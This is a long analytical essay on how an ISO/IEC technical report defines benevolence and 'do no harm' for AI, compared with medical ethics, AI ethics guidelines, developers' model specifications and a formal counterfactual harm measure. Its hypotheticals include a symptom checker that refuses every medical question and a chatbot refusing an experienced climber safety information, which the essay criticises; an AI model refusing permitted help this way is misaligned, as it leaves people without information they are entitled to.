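The change from wanting to do good to doing good has the largest effect. SC 42 does not explain it, but the reason is probably that nobody then has to decide whether a machine can want anything. Results are also easier to examine than motives. However, good results in the past are a weaker guide to the future than a known motive. Suppose a health insurer's app sends patients to the cheapest clinic in town, which also happens to be the best. Patients get good care and believe that the app does good. If a cheaper and worse clinic opens, the app will start sending them there. Patients would have foreseen this if they had asked what the app was for, but not if they had looked only at its results.

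Omitting the trustor matters most where a system affects people differently. SC 42 gives the example of face recognition on surveillance video. A shopkeeper may believe that such a system does good because it catches thieves, while a customer it has twice mistaken for a thief believes the opposite. Under the 1995 definition, these are judgments about benevolence towards two different people, and both can be correct. Clause 5.3 gives no way to distinguish these judgments or choose between them. Later in the report, SC 42 insists that anyone who discusses trustworthy AI should specify "who trusts whom in what aspects of AI development and use". This would solve the problem, but SC 42 does not apply the advice to benevolence.

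Leaving the trustor out has an advantage, because a principle against doing harm can protect people to whom benevolence towards the trustor offers nothing. SC 42 defines stakeholders broadly enough to include people whom a system affects without their knowledge. A passer-by on the surveillance video, for example, may not know that the system exists, and so cannot trust it or form any belief about its goodwill.

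Clause 5.3 contains no equivalent to the exclusion of profit. SC 42 raises the subject of profit only in its list of stakeholder types, where it mentions a theory of management in which companies consider the benefits to employees, customers, society and others as well as shareholders' profits. It does not connect this theory with benevolence.

The phrase "in other terms" joins two claims, one of which can be true while the other is false. The first is about what people believe, which a researcher could test with a questionnaire, while the second is about what the system does, which would require an inspection. A dangerous product with a good reputation would pass only the questionnaire. The phrase also treats doing good and avoiding harm as equivalent, although a system could avoid harm completely without ever helping anyone.

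The meta-analysis that SC 42 cites gives the harm principle some support, since one of the five questionnaire items on benevolence was that the trustee "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me". SC 42's second wording resembles that item but lacks "knowingly", which tied the item to the trustee's state of mind, and "me", which tied it to a particular trustor.

### Three headings for the same quality

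Respecting a principle is close to what the ABI model calls integrity. It is even closer to SC 42's own explanation of integrity as respect for sound moral and ethical principles, since "do no harm" is such a principle. A system that respects it would therefore fit SC 42's explanations of both integrity and benevolence. The 1995 paper describes a manager who has high integrity but no particular attachment to an employee. SC 42's explanations could not distinguish this manager from a benevolent one, because any manager with sound enough principles would also count as benevolent.

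Avoiding harm also appears under ability, because SC 42 lists safety among the attributes of ability. If a tumour-detection system rarely sends healthy patients for surgery, SC 42's wording would let an assessor credit this to ability as safety, to integrity as respect for a moral principle, and to benevolence as doing no harm. Only safety gives an engineer something that could be measured, because it has a definition and a body of standards.

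The report lists no attributes for benevolence, and the ones it lists for integrity do not cover its moral meaning. Completeness, accuracy, certainty and consistency describe information. They match the report's formal definition of integrity, which comes from information security and concerns protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets. A database of people's religious beliefs could have all of these attributes, whatever its owner planned to do with it.

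The word "benevolence" does not occur in TR 24028 outside clause 5.3. In a note to its definition of trustworthiness, SC 42 lists 12 characteristics: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. Integrity is the only one of the three ABI terms on the list, and it has the information-security meaning. The list begins with "for instance", so SC 42 has not ruled benevolence out. But when SC 42 returns to the meta-analysis in a later clause on reliability, it mentions only ability, which it divides into reliability, resilience and robustness.

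### Which harms count?

Clause 5.3 does not explain the "Do No Harm" principle, but the report defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. SC 42 took this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps standards writers deal with safety. Elsewhere in the report, SC 42 uses the word more broadly.

One of SC 42's examples is a job applicant who has trouble understanding why an employer rejected them. Suppose the employer screened applications with AI that scored older people too low because its training data was biased. Whether the applicant was harmed depends on which passage the reader applies.

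| Passage in TR 24028 | What it covers | Does the rejection count? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Health, property and the environment | Probably not |
| Precautionary principle | Also people's rights and freedom, any kind of life, a species or a community | Yes, if the applicant had a right to equal treatment |
| Safety | Tangible harm, and intangible harm to social and cultural environments | Perhaps, if many employers use the same software |
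| Freedom from risk | Economic status, human life, health and the environment | Yes, if it puts the applicant's income at risk |

Many of the problems that SC 42 discusses in detail fall outside the formal definition of harm. It warns that threats to privacy can affect people's self-determination, dignity and fundamental rights. It also lists autonomy among the things a stakeholder may value, and notes that advertising or political messages targeted through AI profiling can erode it. People can lose dignity or autonomy without any damage to health, property or the environment, so a company that used the formal definition to apply "do no harm" could ignore both losses.

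Freedom from risk, in the last row of the table, is the closest thing to a measurable version of the principle. The same 2011 standard that defines trust defines it as the degree to which a product or system reduces the potential risk to economic status, human life, health or the environment. SC 42 places new social requirements for AI in this category. The 2011 standard belongs to the SQuaRE family, which includes separate standards for measuring software quality. But SC 42 cautions that those standards were meant for traditional software with explicit logic, and may need extending for systems that learn from data.

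Freedom from risk is a weaker requirement than "do no harm". Guide 51 assumes that all products and systems carry some risk, and treats a product as safe once its maker has reduced that risk to a tolerable level. Taken literally, "do no harm" would forbid a driverless car that injures one person in a billion miles, but a safety engineer might well approve it.

In the risk management process that SC 42 recommends, an organisation identifies its stakeholders and what they value, assesses the risks, and decides how to treat them based on its own objectives and tolerance for risk. The organisation may be careful, but the applicant has no say in how much risk of unfair rejection is acceptable. In the ABI model, a trustor had grounds to accept such an arrangement if they believed the other party cared about them. Clause 5.3 replaces that belief with the "do no harm" principle, which the organisation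 applies using its own judgment.

SC 42 also writes that people expect AI systems not to cause any "unintentional harm". The word "unintentional" is common in safety engineering, which usually deals with accidents and malfunctions. It excludes deliberate harm, such as an employer setting hiring software to reject older applicants. The omission is notable because deliberate harm is the clearest evidence against benevolence, and this passage comes closest to restating the "do no harm" principle.

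SC 42 deals with part of this problem under the term "abuse". Following a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, it divides the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse. Abuse means setting up an automated system "without adequately respecting the end user's interests", for example by making it hard for the user to override. This is the closest the report comes to describing a lack of goodwill. The fault lies with whoever set the system up, which agrees with Singh and Mayer's view that benevolence belongs to the technology and the organisation together. But the definition covers only the end user, who in the hiring example is the employer's recruiter, not the applicant.

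### Where intent returns

Clause 5.3 leaves out what the trustee wants, but SC 42 returns to it twice. In the report's conclusions, it warns that people may lack trust in the reliability, effectiveness, fairness "and even the intent of AI applications". If people distrust an application because they doubt the intent behind it, evidence of its good results may not reassure them. The patient who discovers why the insurer's app chose a clinic doubts the intent behind the choice, even though the care was good.

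In the other passage, SC 42 suggests that a product label could tell users they are dealing with an AI agent and declare the system's "intent/purpose". With the slash, SC 42 treats the two words as interchangeable, much as Lee and See had replaced benevolence with the designer's purpose. The label could also give the model's risks and limitations, the date of its last performance assessment, and the source and date of its training data.

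A declared purpose needs some check, because a company can write anything on a label. SC 42's discussion of explanations suggests how a check could work, though SC 42 does not propose one for intent. An explanation before use describes what the system is for and how it works in general. An explanation after the fact shows how the system reached a particular result. Ideally the two are consistent. If hiring software is labelled as selecting the best-qualified applicants, but explanations of individual decisions show that age was often the deciding factor, then the label is wrong.

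That would show that the software does not do what the label declares, but not whether the employer meant to exclude older people or had failed to notice. SC 42 similarly says that an explanation of a credit decision may show that gender had a large influence on the result without showing what standard could justify this. To justify a decision, someone has to refer to the regulations, standards and organisational processes around the software.

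### Benefit and risk as separate qualities

ISO still lists the 2020 edition of TR 24028 as published, but three new ISO/IEC standards have since replaced the software standard from which SC 42 took its definitions of trust and freedom from risk. One of them, *Quality-in-use model* (2023), deals with the effects of using a system. It defines quality in use as the extent to which a system, in a specified context, meets or exceeds stakeholders' needs "to achieve specified beneficial goals or outcomes".

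The software architecture project arc42 summarises the model's three main characteristics:

- Beneficialness is the extent of the benefit that results from using a product, system or service.
- Freedom from risk is the extent to which the product or system reduces potential risks. The list of things at risk now includes society, financial values and enterprise activities as well as economic status, life, health and the environment.
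- Acceptability is the extent to which people respond favourably when they accept or install something.

These characteristics roughly separate the ideas that clause 5.3 had combined. Doing good comes under beneficialness, avoiding harm under freedom from risk, and people's favourable view of the system partly under acceptability. For example, hiring software could halve the time an employer needs to fill a vacancy, expose older applicants to unfair rejection, and be popular with recruiters. An assessor using the 2023 model would record these as three separate findings, while one following the wording in TR 24028 would have to fit them into one judgment about benevolence.

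The 2023 model is also more specific about who benefits or bears the risk. ISO/IEC call the consequences for people who interact with a product directly "effect" and the consequences for other people "influence". In the hiring example, the recruiter experiences the effects and the applicant the influences. An assessor can therefore ask about each of them, which partly restores the question "benevolent towards whom?". None of the three characteristics includes the motive behind the benefit. Somebody has to specify the beneficial goals, and if only the employer does, the software can score well without helping any applicant.

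*Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use*, a paper on the revised model, explains that beneficialness and acceptability need new measurement methods, so an existing measurement standard, ISO/IEC 25022, needs revision. Usability also needs a method because it is now part of beneficialness. A system could therefore be rated as somewhat beneficial just for being easy to use, which is similar to the problem of treating helpfulness as benevolence.

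In the same revision, ISO/IEC also addressed the avoidance of harm in the new edition of the product quality standard. It added safety as a characteristic of the product itself, with risk identification as one of its parts. Engineers can therefore examine safety in the product before release and freedom from risk once people are using it.

### Benefits minus costs

Five years after TR 24028, SC 42 returned to the idea of doing good in another ISO/IEC technical report, *Beneficial AI systems* (2025). Its main clauses describe eight kinds of benefit (functional, economic, environmental, social, societal, cultural, intellectual and personal) but do not use the word "benevolence". SC 42 says people perceive an AI system as beneficial when it works as designed, is trustworthy, and creates lasting net value through purposeful and responsible use.

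SC 42 reverses the order of the ABI model, in which benevolence contributes to trustworthiness, by making trustworthiness one of the conditions for finding a system beneficial. It refers readers to TR 24028 for the factors that contribute to trustworthiness. TR 24028 gives benevolence as an example of one of those factors and describes it as the belief that the system does good. Together, the two reports are nearly circular, since people would see a system as beneficial partly because they trust it, and trust it partly because they believe it does good.

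SC 42 suggests a simple way to express the value of a system:

value = benefit − cost

Suppose an employer expects hiring software to save £100,000 a year and cost £30,000 to run, for a net value of £70,000. If the employer also counts the harm to wrongly rejected applicants and prices it at £20,000, the value falls to £50,000 and the software still looks beneficial. If it prices the same harm at £100,000, the value falls to minus £30,000. The result therefore depends on how the employer, rather than the applicants, prices the harm.

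SC 42 recognises the difficulty and suggests giving certain negative impacts a high weight, or even one so high that no benefit can outweigh them. Its examples of negative impacts are much wider than the definition of harm in TR 24028, and include discrimination, disinformation, anti-competitive practices and damage to the dignity of a cultural group. A strict "do no harm" principle would give every one of them a weight that no benefit could exceed. With lower weights, the equation allows some people to suffer for the benefit of others, which the wording in TR 24028 does not.

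Many benefits and costs also have no common unit. SC 42 gives the example of an AI system that helps preserve a language with few remaining speakers. It's hard to compare that cultural benefit with the cost of developing and storing the model. SC 42 therefore recommends treating value as a set of separate components rather than a single number. An assessor could then see that the hiring software has high economic value and negative social value, but would still have to decide whether to use it.

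The order of the steps suggests whose interests come first. In SC 42's example of how a system creates value, the maker studies market demand, builds the system and markets it, and the customer then decides whether to buy it by weighing the costs and benefits. The impact on people other than the maker and customer comes at the eighth of nine steps, after the customer has started using the system. The maker can assess potential effects on these people earlier, and SC 42 mentions consulting them at the start, but neither is compulsory.

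In some of SC 42's examples, benefit is hard to tell from ability. One concerns a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pathologist scored 0.9664 at telling slides with cancer from slides without it. When the winning team combined the pathologist's judgments with those of its AI system, the score rose to 0.9948. This is plainly good for patients, but it is an improvement in performance, and SC 42 had used finding a tumour in a medical image to illustrate ability in TR 24028.

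In the 2025 report, SC 42 observes that a "well-intentioned desire" to create AI for good can be one of a maker's motives for going ahead with a system after studying the market, but it expects the maker's goal to be economic in most cases. It advises makers to understand the values of users and the wider community so that they can produce ethical systems that people will perceive as trustworthy. A maker could follow this advice out of concern for those people or purely to sell more software, and only the first would be benevolence under the 1995 definition.

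In the report's definition of an AI system, the aims also come from people. SC 42 takes the definition from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology, which describes an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". On that definition, whether hiring software is meant to do applicants good depends on what the people who set its objectives intend. The value equation has no term for their intentions. If two companies sold identical software at the same price, one out of concern for applicants and the other only for profit, the equation would give both products the same value.

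## Is doing no harm the same as doing good?

Doctors have worked with both ideas for more than two thousand years. The closest wording to "first, do no harm" is in the *Epidemics*, an ancient Greek medical text associated with Hippocrates, though many people believe the phrase comes from the Hippocratic Oath. The *Epidemics* tells doctors to make a habit of two things: "to help, or at least to do no harm". Helping comes first, and avoiding harm is what a doctor can still do when help is impossible, but the popular version mentions only avoiding harm.

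### Two duties in medical ethics

In their 1979 textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress separated the duty not to inflict harm (non-maleficence) from the duty to help others (beneficence), which includes preventing harm, removing it and promoting good. A nurse who injects the wrong drug breaches the duty of non-maleficence. If she sees a patient choking and walks on, she breaches the duty of beneficence, even though she did not cause the choking.

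*The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why the two principles are separated. Beneficence usually demands more because it requires people to act, whereas non-maleficence only requires them to refrain from causing harm. People must follow the rules against harm impartially, but they may often choose whom to help. A doctor may spend her free Saturdays treating people in one village and not another, but she may not harm anyone in either. The rules against harm also give lawmakers moral reasons to prohibit and punish certain conduct, which rules of beneficence rarely do.

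Beauchamp allows for exceptions. Ordinary morality seems to require everyone to make some effort to rescue a stranger when the risk to themselves is minimal, and some legal systems punish people who do not.

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a general duty to help. Bernard Gert held that morality obliges people only to avoid causing harm, and that helping is an admirable ideal. On his view, someone who never helps a stranger has done nothing wrong. Most moral philosophers accept both a duty not to harm and a duty to help, and treat them as distinct.

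Beneficence is also different from benevolence. Beauchamp uses "beneficence" for actions and rules that aim at other people's good, and "benevolence" for the character trait of being disposed to act that way. The Good Samaritan in the New Testament, who tends a man robbers left half-dead, has both. But one can exist without the other. A salesperson who gives good advice only for the commission benefits the customer without being benevolent, while a devoted mentor who ruins a protégé's career is benevolent but does no good.

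### Silence, surgery and restraint

In TR 24028, SC 42 treated doing good and respecting "do no harm" as the same thing. Three cases show where they come apart.

Suppose a clinic puts a symptom checker on its website and sets it to decline every medical question. A man types that he has chest pain and a numb arm, and the program replies that it cannot discuss his health. The program has done no good, but it has also done no harm, at least if harm means leaving someone worse off than they would have been without it.

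The program also falls short of quite a modest duty to help. Beauchamp describes an influential account of when a person must help another:

- The other person risks a significant loss or damage to a basic interest.
- The helper's action is necessary to prevent it.
- The action is likely to succeed.
- It poses no significant risk, cost or burden to the helper.
- The expected benefit outweighs any burden that remains.

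A sentence telling the man to call an ambulance would take the clinic almost no effort and might save his life. Only the benefit is in doubt, because he might call one without being told.

The program's silence reveals little about anyone's motives. One clinic might have restricted the program because an earlier version gave dangerous advice and its staff worried about patients. Another might have done so because its insurer insisted. Patients of both clinics would see the same message. In *Towards the Ultimate Programming Language*, Sawicki, Śmiałek and Skowron (2024) ask whether software can be benevolent, starting from Aristotle's idea of wishing another person well. They argue that a benevolent party must understand someone's interests and actively want to help realise them, and that "mere observation is not enough". The silent program is not benevolent by this standard, though the clinic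 that worried about its patients may be.

Some medical treatments raise the opposite problem, because they can do good only by doing some harm. In radiotherapy, any dose strong enough to destroy a tumour will also damage some healthy tissue, so treatment-planning software that obeyed "do no harm" literally would have to recommend no treatment.

Doctors read the phrase differently. According to Beauchamp, when a physician professes to "do no harm", people usually take it as a promise to strive for more good than harm, not to cause no harm at all. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1978 and which still underlies the country's research ethics, goes further. It places "do no harm" under the principle of beneficence, alongside rules to balance benefits against risks and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. On this reading, "do no harm" implies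 doing some good. But SC 42 gave no sign that it meant the phrase in this sense, and an engineer who looks only at the words would not guess it.

The radiotherapy case also shows that someone can be benevolent and still knowingly cause harm. Every surgeon would fail the questionnaire item "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me" if it were read literally. Patients presumably read it more generously, because they care why the surgeon is willing to hurt them. A surgeon who operates to cure a patient and one who operates mainly for the fee may make the same incision, but if a safer and cheaper treatment became available, only the first would have a reason to recommend it.

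In the remaining case, a system causes no harm only because something stops it. A lender builds a chatbot to talk customers into loans they cannot afford. A regulator orders the lender to install a filter, which blocks every such offer before the customer sees it. An inspector would find no harmed customers, but the offers would reach customers again as soon as the filter failed.

Customers would be wrong to infer goodwill from this record, just as employees would be wrong to infer it from the record of a manager under tight controls. The chatbot may not even satisfy non-maleficence. The Belmont principle requires researchers to refrain intentionally from causing injury, but neither the chatbot nor the lender is refraining from anything, because the regulator is preventing the harm.

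If the lender had installed the filter itself after reading customers' complaints, the software and its behaviour would be the same, but customers would have some evidence that the lender cared what happened to them. This supports Singh and Mayer's combined approach.

### The case for the narrower principle

SC 42 may still have chosen the more useful principle for judging machines, partly because it also covers third parties, such as the passer-by on the surveillance video. This protection matters more when a user's interests conflict with someone else's. If a landlord asked for pretexts to evict a tenant, an assistant devoted solely to the landlord would supply them, but a rule against harm would protect the tenant too.

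A rule against harm can protect everyone because one person can refrain from injuring anyone. Nobody can help everyone, so a duty to help needs a limit, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Peter Singer first argued that people in rich countries must give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. He later proposed publicly advocating a lower standard, such as a tenth of income. Liam Murphy would require each person to give only what they would have to give if everyone did their part. A standards body that told companies to do good would also have to set a limit. It would have to decide, for instance, whether a clinic with a working symptom checker must translate it into every language its patients speak.

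Respect for people's choices is another reason to be cautious about a duty to do good. Paternalism means intentionally overriding a person's known preferences in order to benefit them or protect them from harm. A shopping app that quietly removed wine from a customer's basket to protect their health would be paternalistic. A company that only had to avoid harm would have less reason to interfere.

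Some writers hope to avoid the problem by steering people towards choices those people supposedly already want to make. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call this libertarian paternalism, and would let people refuse the "nudge". Beauchamp objects that what an informed and competent person chooses is generally the best evidence of what they value. The app's designers might believe that the customer wants to drink less, but the customer's decision to put wine in the basket is evidence against that.

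The narrower principle is also easier to check, because an inspector can look for specific violations. A company either revealed patients' records or did not. It is much harder to say whether the company has done enough good, which is one reason courts seldom punish people for failing to help.

The argument about third parties is the strongest of these. It shows that every AI system needs limits on what it does to others, even if it has goodwill towards its user. This gives SC 42 a reason to add "do no harm" to benevolence, but not to replace benevolence with it. The tenant needs protection from the assistant, but the landlord may still want to know whether the assistant is on the landlord's side.

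The argument about paternalism is weaker than it looks, because people can override someone's wishes to protect them from harm as easily as to benefit them. A chatbot might refuse to explain the risks of free climbing to an experienced climber because climbing is dangerous, and the company could defend the refusal under "do no harm". Respect for autonomy, which Beauchamp and Childress made a separate principle, protects the climber from such a refusal. Beauchamp notes that hardly anyone would justify overriding a person's wishes for their benefit unless several conditions hold. The person must face a substantial and preventable harm or loss of a benefit, and the intervention must be likely to work, do more good than harm and restrict the person's autonomy as little as possible. Refusing to answer the climber would probably not meet these conditions, since the information might make the climb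 safer.

Checking for harm is also harder than the records example suggests. In medicine, patients and professionals can reasonably disagree about what counts as a harm or a benefit. If a drug prolongs a pianist's life but leaves her hands numb, her oncologist may see it as a benefit while she sees it as a serious harm. Anyone who tests a system against "do no harm" therefore has to ask about the interests of the person affected, much as they would when testing whether it does good.

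Even Gert's view does not support "do no harm" as a complete standard for many AI systems. He accepted that people in particular roles, such as doctors, have duties to help that strangers do not. A company that offers a program as a medical adviser invites patients to treat the program somewhat like a doctor, so patients could reasonably complain that the silent symptom checker did not do its job. The duty to help them would fall on the clinic or the company, since the program holds no professional post.

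### How AI ethics documents chose between them

By the time SC 42 published TR 24028 in 2020, others had adapted the medical principles for AI and kept the duty to do good separate from the duty to do no harm. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six earlier sets of AI principles and grouped their contents under five headings. They took four from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability, which covers both understanding how a system works and knowing who answers for it.

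*AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Atomium-EISMD, 2019) includes a beneficence principle that covers promoting well-being, preserving dignity and sustaining the planet. Its non-maleficence principle covers privacy, security and "capability caution", which means being careful about how powerful AI could become. The two lists barely overlap. For example, a hospital could fully protect its patients' records while using software that improves no one's health.

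Floridi and colleagues also had a reason to give beneficence its own place, because they worried that people might use AI too little out of fear of overusing or misusing it. A hospital that rejects a sound diagnostic program for fear of scandal may cause no injury that an inspector could attribute to it, but some patients will miss an earlier diagnosis. A framework that contained only "do no harm" would give the hospital no reason to count that loss.

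The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted all five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and credited both AI4People and Beauchamp and Childress. Under "Do Good", the group said people should design AI systems to improve individual and collective well-being. Its examples included protecting the democratic process, providing services cheaply and generating wealth. Under "Do no Harm", it said AI systems should not harm human beings, whether physically, psychologically, financially or socially. It asked for particular attention to vulnerable groups and extended the principle to animals and the environment.

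The group's "Do Good" principle is wider than benevolence in the ABI model, because society as a whole can benefit while a particular user does not. A city could use AI to cut the cost of its welfare office while making life harder for one claimant. The draft comes closer to addressing motive under its explicability principle, where the group said people should know the intentions of those who develop and deploy a system. SC 42 lists the draft in the bibliography of TR 24028, so the subcommittee knew of a document that separated "Do Good" from "Do No Harm". This does not show that SC 42 took its own "Do No Harm" wording from the draft.

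More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. The group's final text, published on 8 April 2019, dropped "Do Good" from the list of principles. The four that remained were respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group explained prevention of harm mainly as a requirement that AI systems neither cause harm nor make it worse, which is closer to non-maleficence than to beneficence. The principle's new name might suggest a duty to step in and help, because Beauchamp and Childress treat preventing harm as part of beneficence.

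Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, gives a partial account of what happened in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and names the inclusion of the "principle of beneficence" as one of the most controversial points in the discussions. The 52 members included academics, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, and they had to adopt the text by consensus. Smuha reports that the most controversial points often did not divide the members into companies on one side and consumer groups on the other.

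Smuha also describes the decision to base the guidelines on fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground. Many rights protect people from interference, which may have made a principle of non-maleficence easier for the group to accept, though this is conjecture. But rights can also require help. In its draft, the group said that individual freedom requires governments and other organisations to intervene so that minorities benefit from equal opportunities.

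The final guidelines kept the idea of doing good at a lower level, in one of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI, societal and environmental well-being. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page explains this requirement as meaning that AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations. A developer following the guidelines would therefore still have to consider benefits, but mostly benefits to humanity and the environment. The requirement gives a particular user no grounds to believe that the developer is concerned for them.

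The final text also limits how far a developer may trade harm against benefit. After commenters asked for guidance on conflicts between principles, the group added it. The guidance says that people cannot balance some rights, such as human dignity, against anything else, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Radiotherapy software could meet this standard because a patient can accept the damage for the sake of a cure, but software that humiliated some patients to improve others' treatment could not.

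The group's choice matched a wider pattern. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed AI guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies and found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but not on beneficence. Organisations may find it easier to agree on avoiding harm because they do not have to agree on what a good life is.

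UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took the same approach in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its first principle is "Proportionality and Do No Harm". Proportionality means that the use of AI should not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires, and that the method should suit the aim and the context. For example, a school taking attendance does not need cameras that analyse pupils' moods.

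Adding proportionality makes "do no harm" easier to apply, because it requires people to compare the means with the aim. Proportionality also brings back part of the question about doing good, since somebody has to say what the system is for. But an aim can be legitimate without being to benefit the person affected. For example, a tax authority may legitimately use AI to find people who have underpaid, even if it has no goodwill towards them.

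### What AI developers now promise

Companies that build general-purpose assistants have had more reason to state a positive duty to help, because customers would not use an assistant that refused everything. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to help out of care for users, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests. Claude should not flatter users or encourage them to depend on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and wants Claude to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them.

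Anthropic says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that excessive caution carries real risks, just as harmful answers do. By this standard, the silence of the clinic's symptom checker would be a fault.

The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create biological weapons, which work like rules of non-maleficence. They restrict what Claude does but don't require it to stop other people from doing the same things. Anthropic points out that Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act. It adds that refusing may still conflict with Claude's other values, so obeying the prohibitions is not the same as doing good.

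OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, also treats maximising helpfulness and freedom for users as one principle and minimising harm as another. OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, limits its help to what is safe and feasible, and says it exists to help users, not flatter them. Because helpfulness is a goal in its own right, a refusal has a downside even when it prevents some harm.

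The two companies describe the positive duty differently. OpenAI's principle is mainly about what users can do with the assistant, so it resembles the helpfulness that McKnight and colleagues proposed as a substitute for benevolence. Anthropic asks its models to care about the user, which is much closer to the 1995 definition. Both documents state what a company wants from its models, and a company can want helpful models because they sell. A user who reads either one learns that the developer has promised more than avoiding harm, but still has to judge why the developer promised it.

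## Can "do no harm" be defined precisely enough to test a system against it?

The claim that the clinic's silent symptom checker did no harm relied on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

The words "would have been" require a comparison, and often more than one is possible. Suppose the clinic had closed a telephone line staffed by nurses to pay for the program. The man with chest pain is no worse off than he would have been with no service at all, but he is worse off than he would have been with the telephone line, because a nurse would have told him to call an ambulance. The program's behavior is the same in both comparisons, so anyone testing it for harm has to choose a baseline first.

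### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that an algorithm could use. They start from a causal model, a set of equations for how actions and other factors produce outcomes. With such a model, a researcher can work out what would have happened to the same person after a different action. In slightly simplified notation, the harm h is:

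h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is the action the system took, and ā is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- x is the context, such as a patient's medical history, which the action cannot change.
- y is the outcome that followed, and y′ is an outcome that could have followed the default action instead.
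- P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given what actually happened.
- U is utility, a number for how good the result is for the person affected.
- Σ means adding up over every possible y′, and max{0, …} means that a negative difference counts as zero.

Harm is therefore the expected shortfall in utility against the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. To estimate harm before acting, the system averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

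Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so 80 per cent of patients survive with either treatment.

To find out who would have lived without treatment, Richens and colleagues give the patients three traits, which they assume are independent. Half are robust enough to recover unaided, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. On these assumptions, 100 typical patients divide as follows.

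| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survives, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

Treatment 2 harms the ten patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for treatment 1. But treatment 2 also benefits ten more patients than treatment 1, so benefit minus harm is 30 patients for both. This equals the number of additional survivors under each treatment, compared with the 50 who survive untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A system that maximises expected utility therefore treats any amount of extra harm as fully offset by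 an equal amount of extra benefit, and ranks the two treatments equally.

To give it a reason, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y)

V is the score the system now maximises, and λ (lambda) is the weight on harm. The system accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. If λ is 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 drops to 0.7.

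Medical statisticians have argued over whether this weight, λ, should be above zero. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) explains that Mueller and Pearl read "first do no harm" as an instruction to weigh the probability of harm more heavily than the probability of benefit. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, which sets λ at zero.

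Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a wide spread of possible returns. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never makes the trade, though the trade can only help her, and may cancel her investment instead. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade, but only if λ, the weight on harm, is at least about 12. If λ is lower, it multiplies the investment by 20 and exposes her to enormous losses. Whoever builds the system has to choose λ, because the formula doesn't set it.

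### Why outcomes are not enough

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. They prove that if a user's preferences depend at all on outcomes, as almost any preferences do, circumstances can change so that maximising the user's expected utility permits strictly harmful actions, even if the system retrains in the new circumstances. A similar result covers every objective based solely on actions, contexts and outcomes, including standard machine learning rewards. Subtracting harm with any λ above zero removes the problem.

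Suppose we change the medical example so that on the coast only robust patients are allergic to treatment 2, while inland only the other patients are. Treatment 2 saves 80 patients in 100 in both places, but it harms 20 on the coast and nobody inland. A rival drug saves 80 and harms 10 in both places, so it is less harmful than treatment 2 on the coast but more harmful inland. A system that scores only actions and outcomes gets the same figures in both places, so if it prefers either drug, it will prefer the more harmful one in one of the two places.

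The proof shows that such circumstances exist, not that they are common. But anyone testing a treatment, or an AI system that recommends one, faces the same difficulty, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. A clinical trial therefore compares different people, and it would show 80 per cent survival both on the coast and inland.

Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on the share of patients harmed when the full causal model is unknown. That share cannot exceed the share who die after treatment or the share who would survive without it, whichever is smaller. The limit is 20 per cent for both treatments, even though treatment 1 harms no one, so an inspector with only the trial's figures could not tell them apart. The inspector would need evidence about why patients died, such as post-mortem examinations that revealed allergic reactions.

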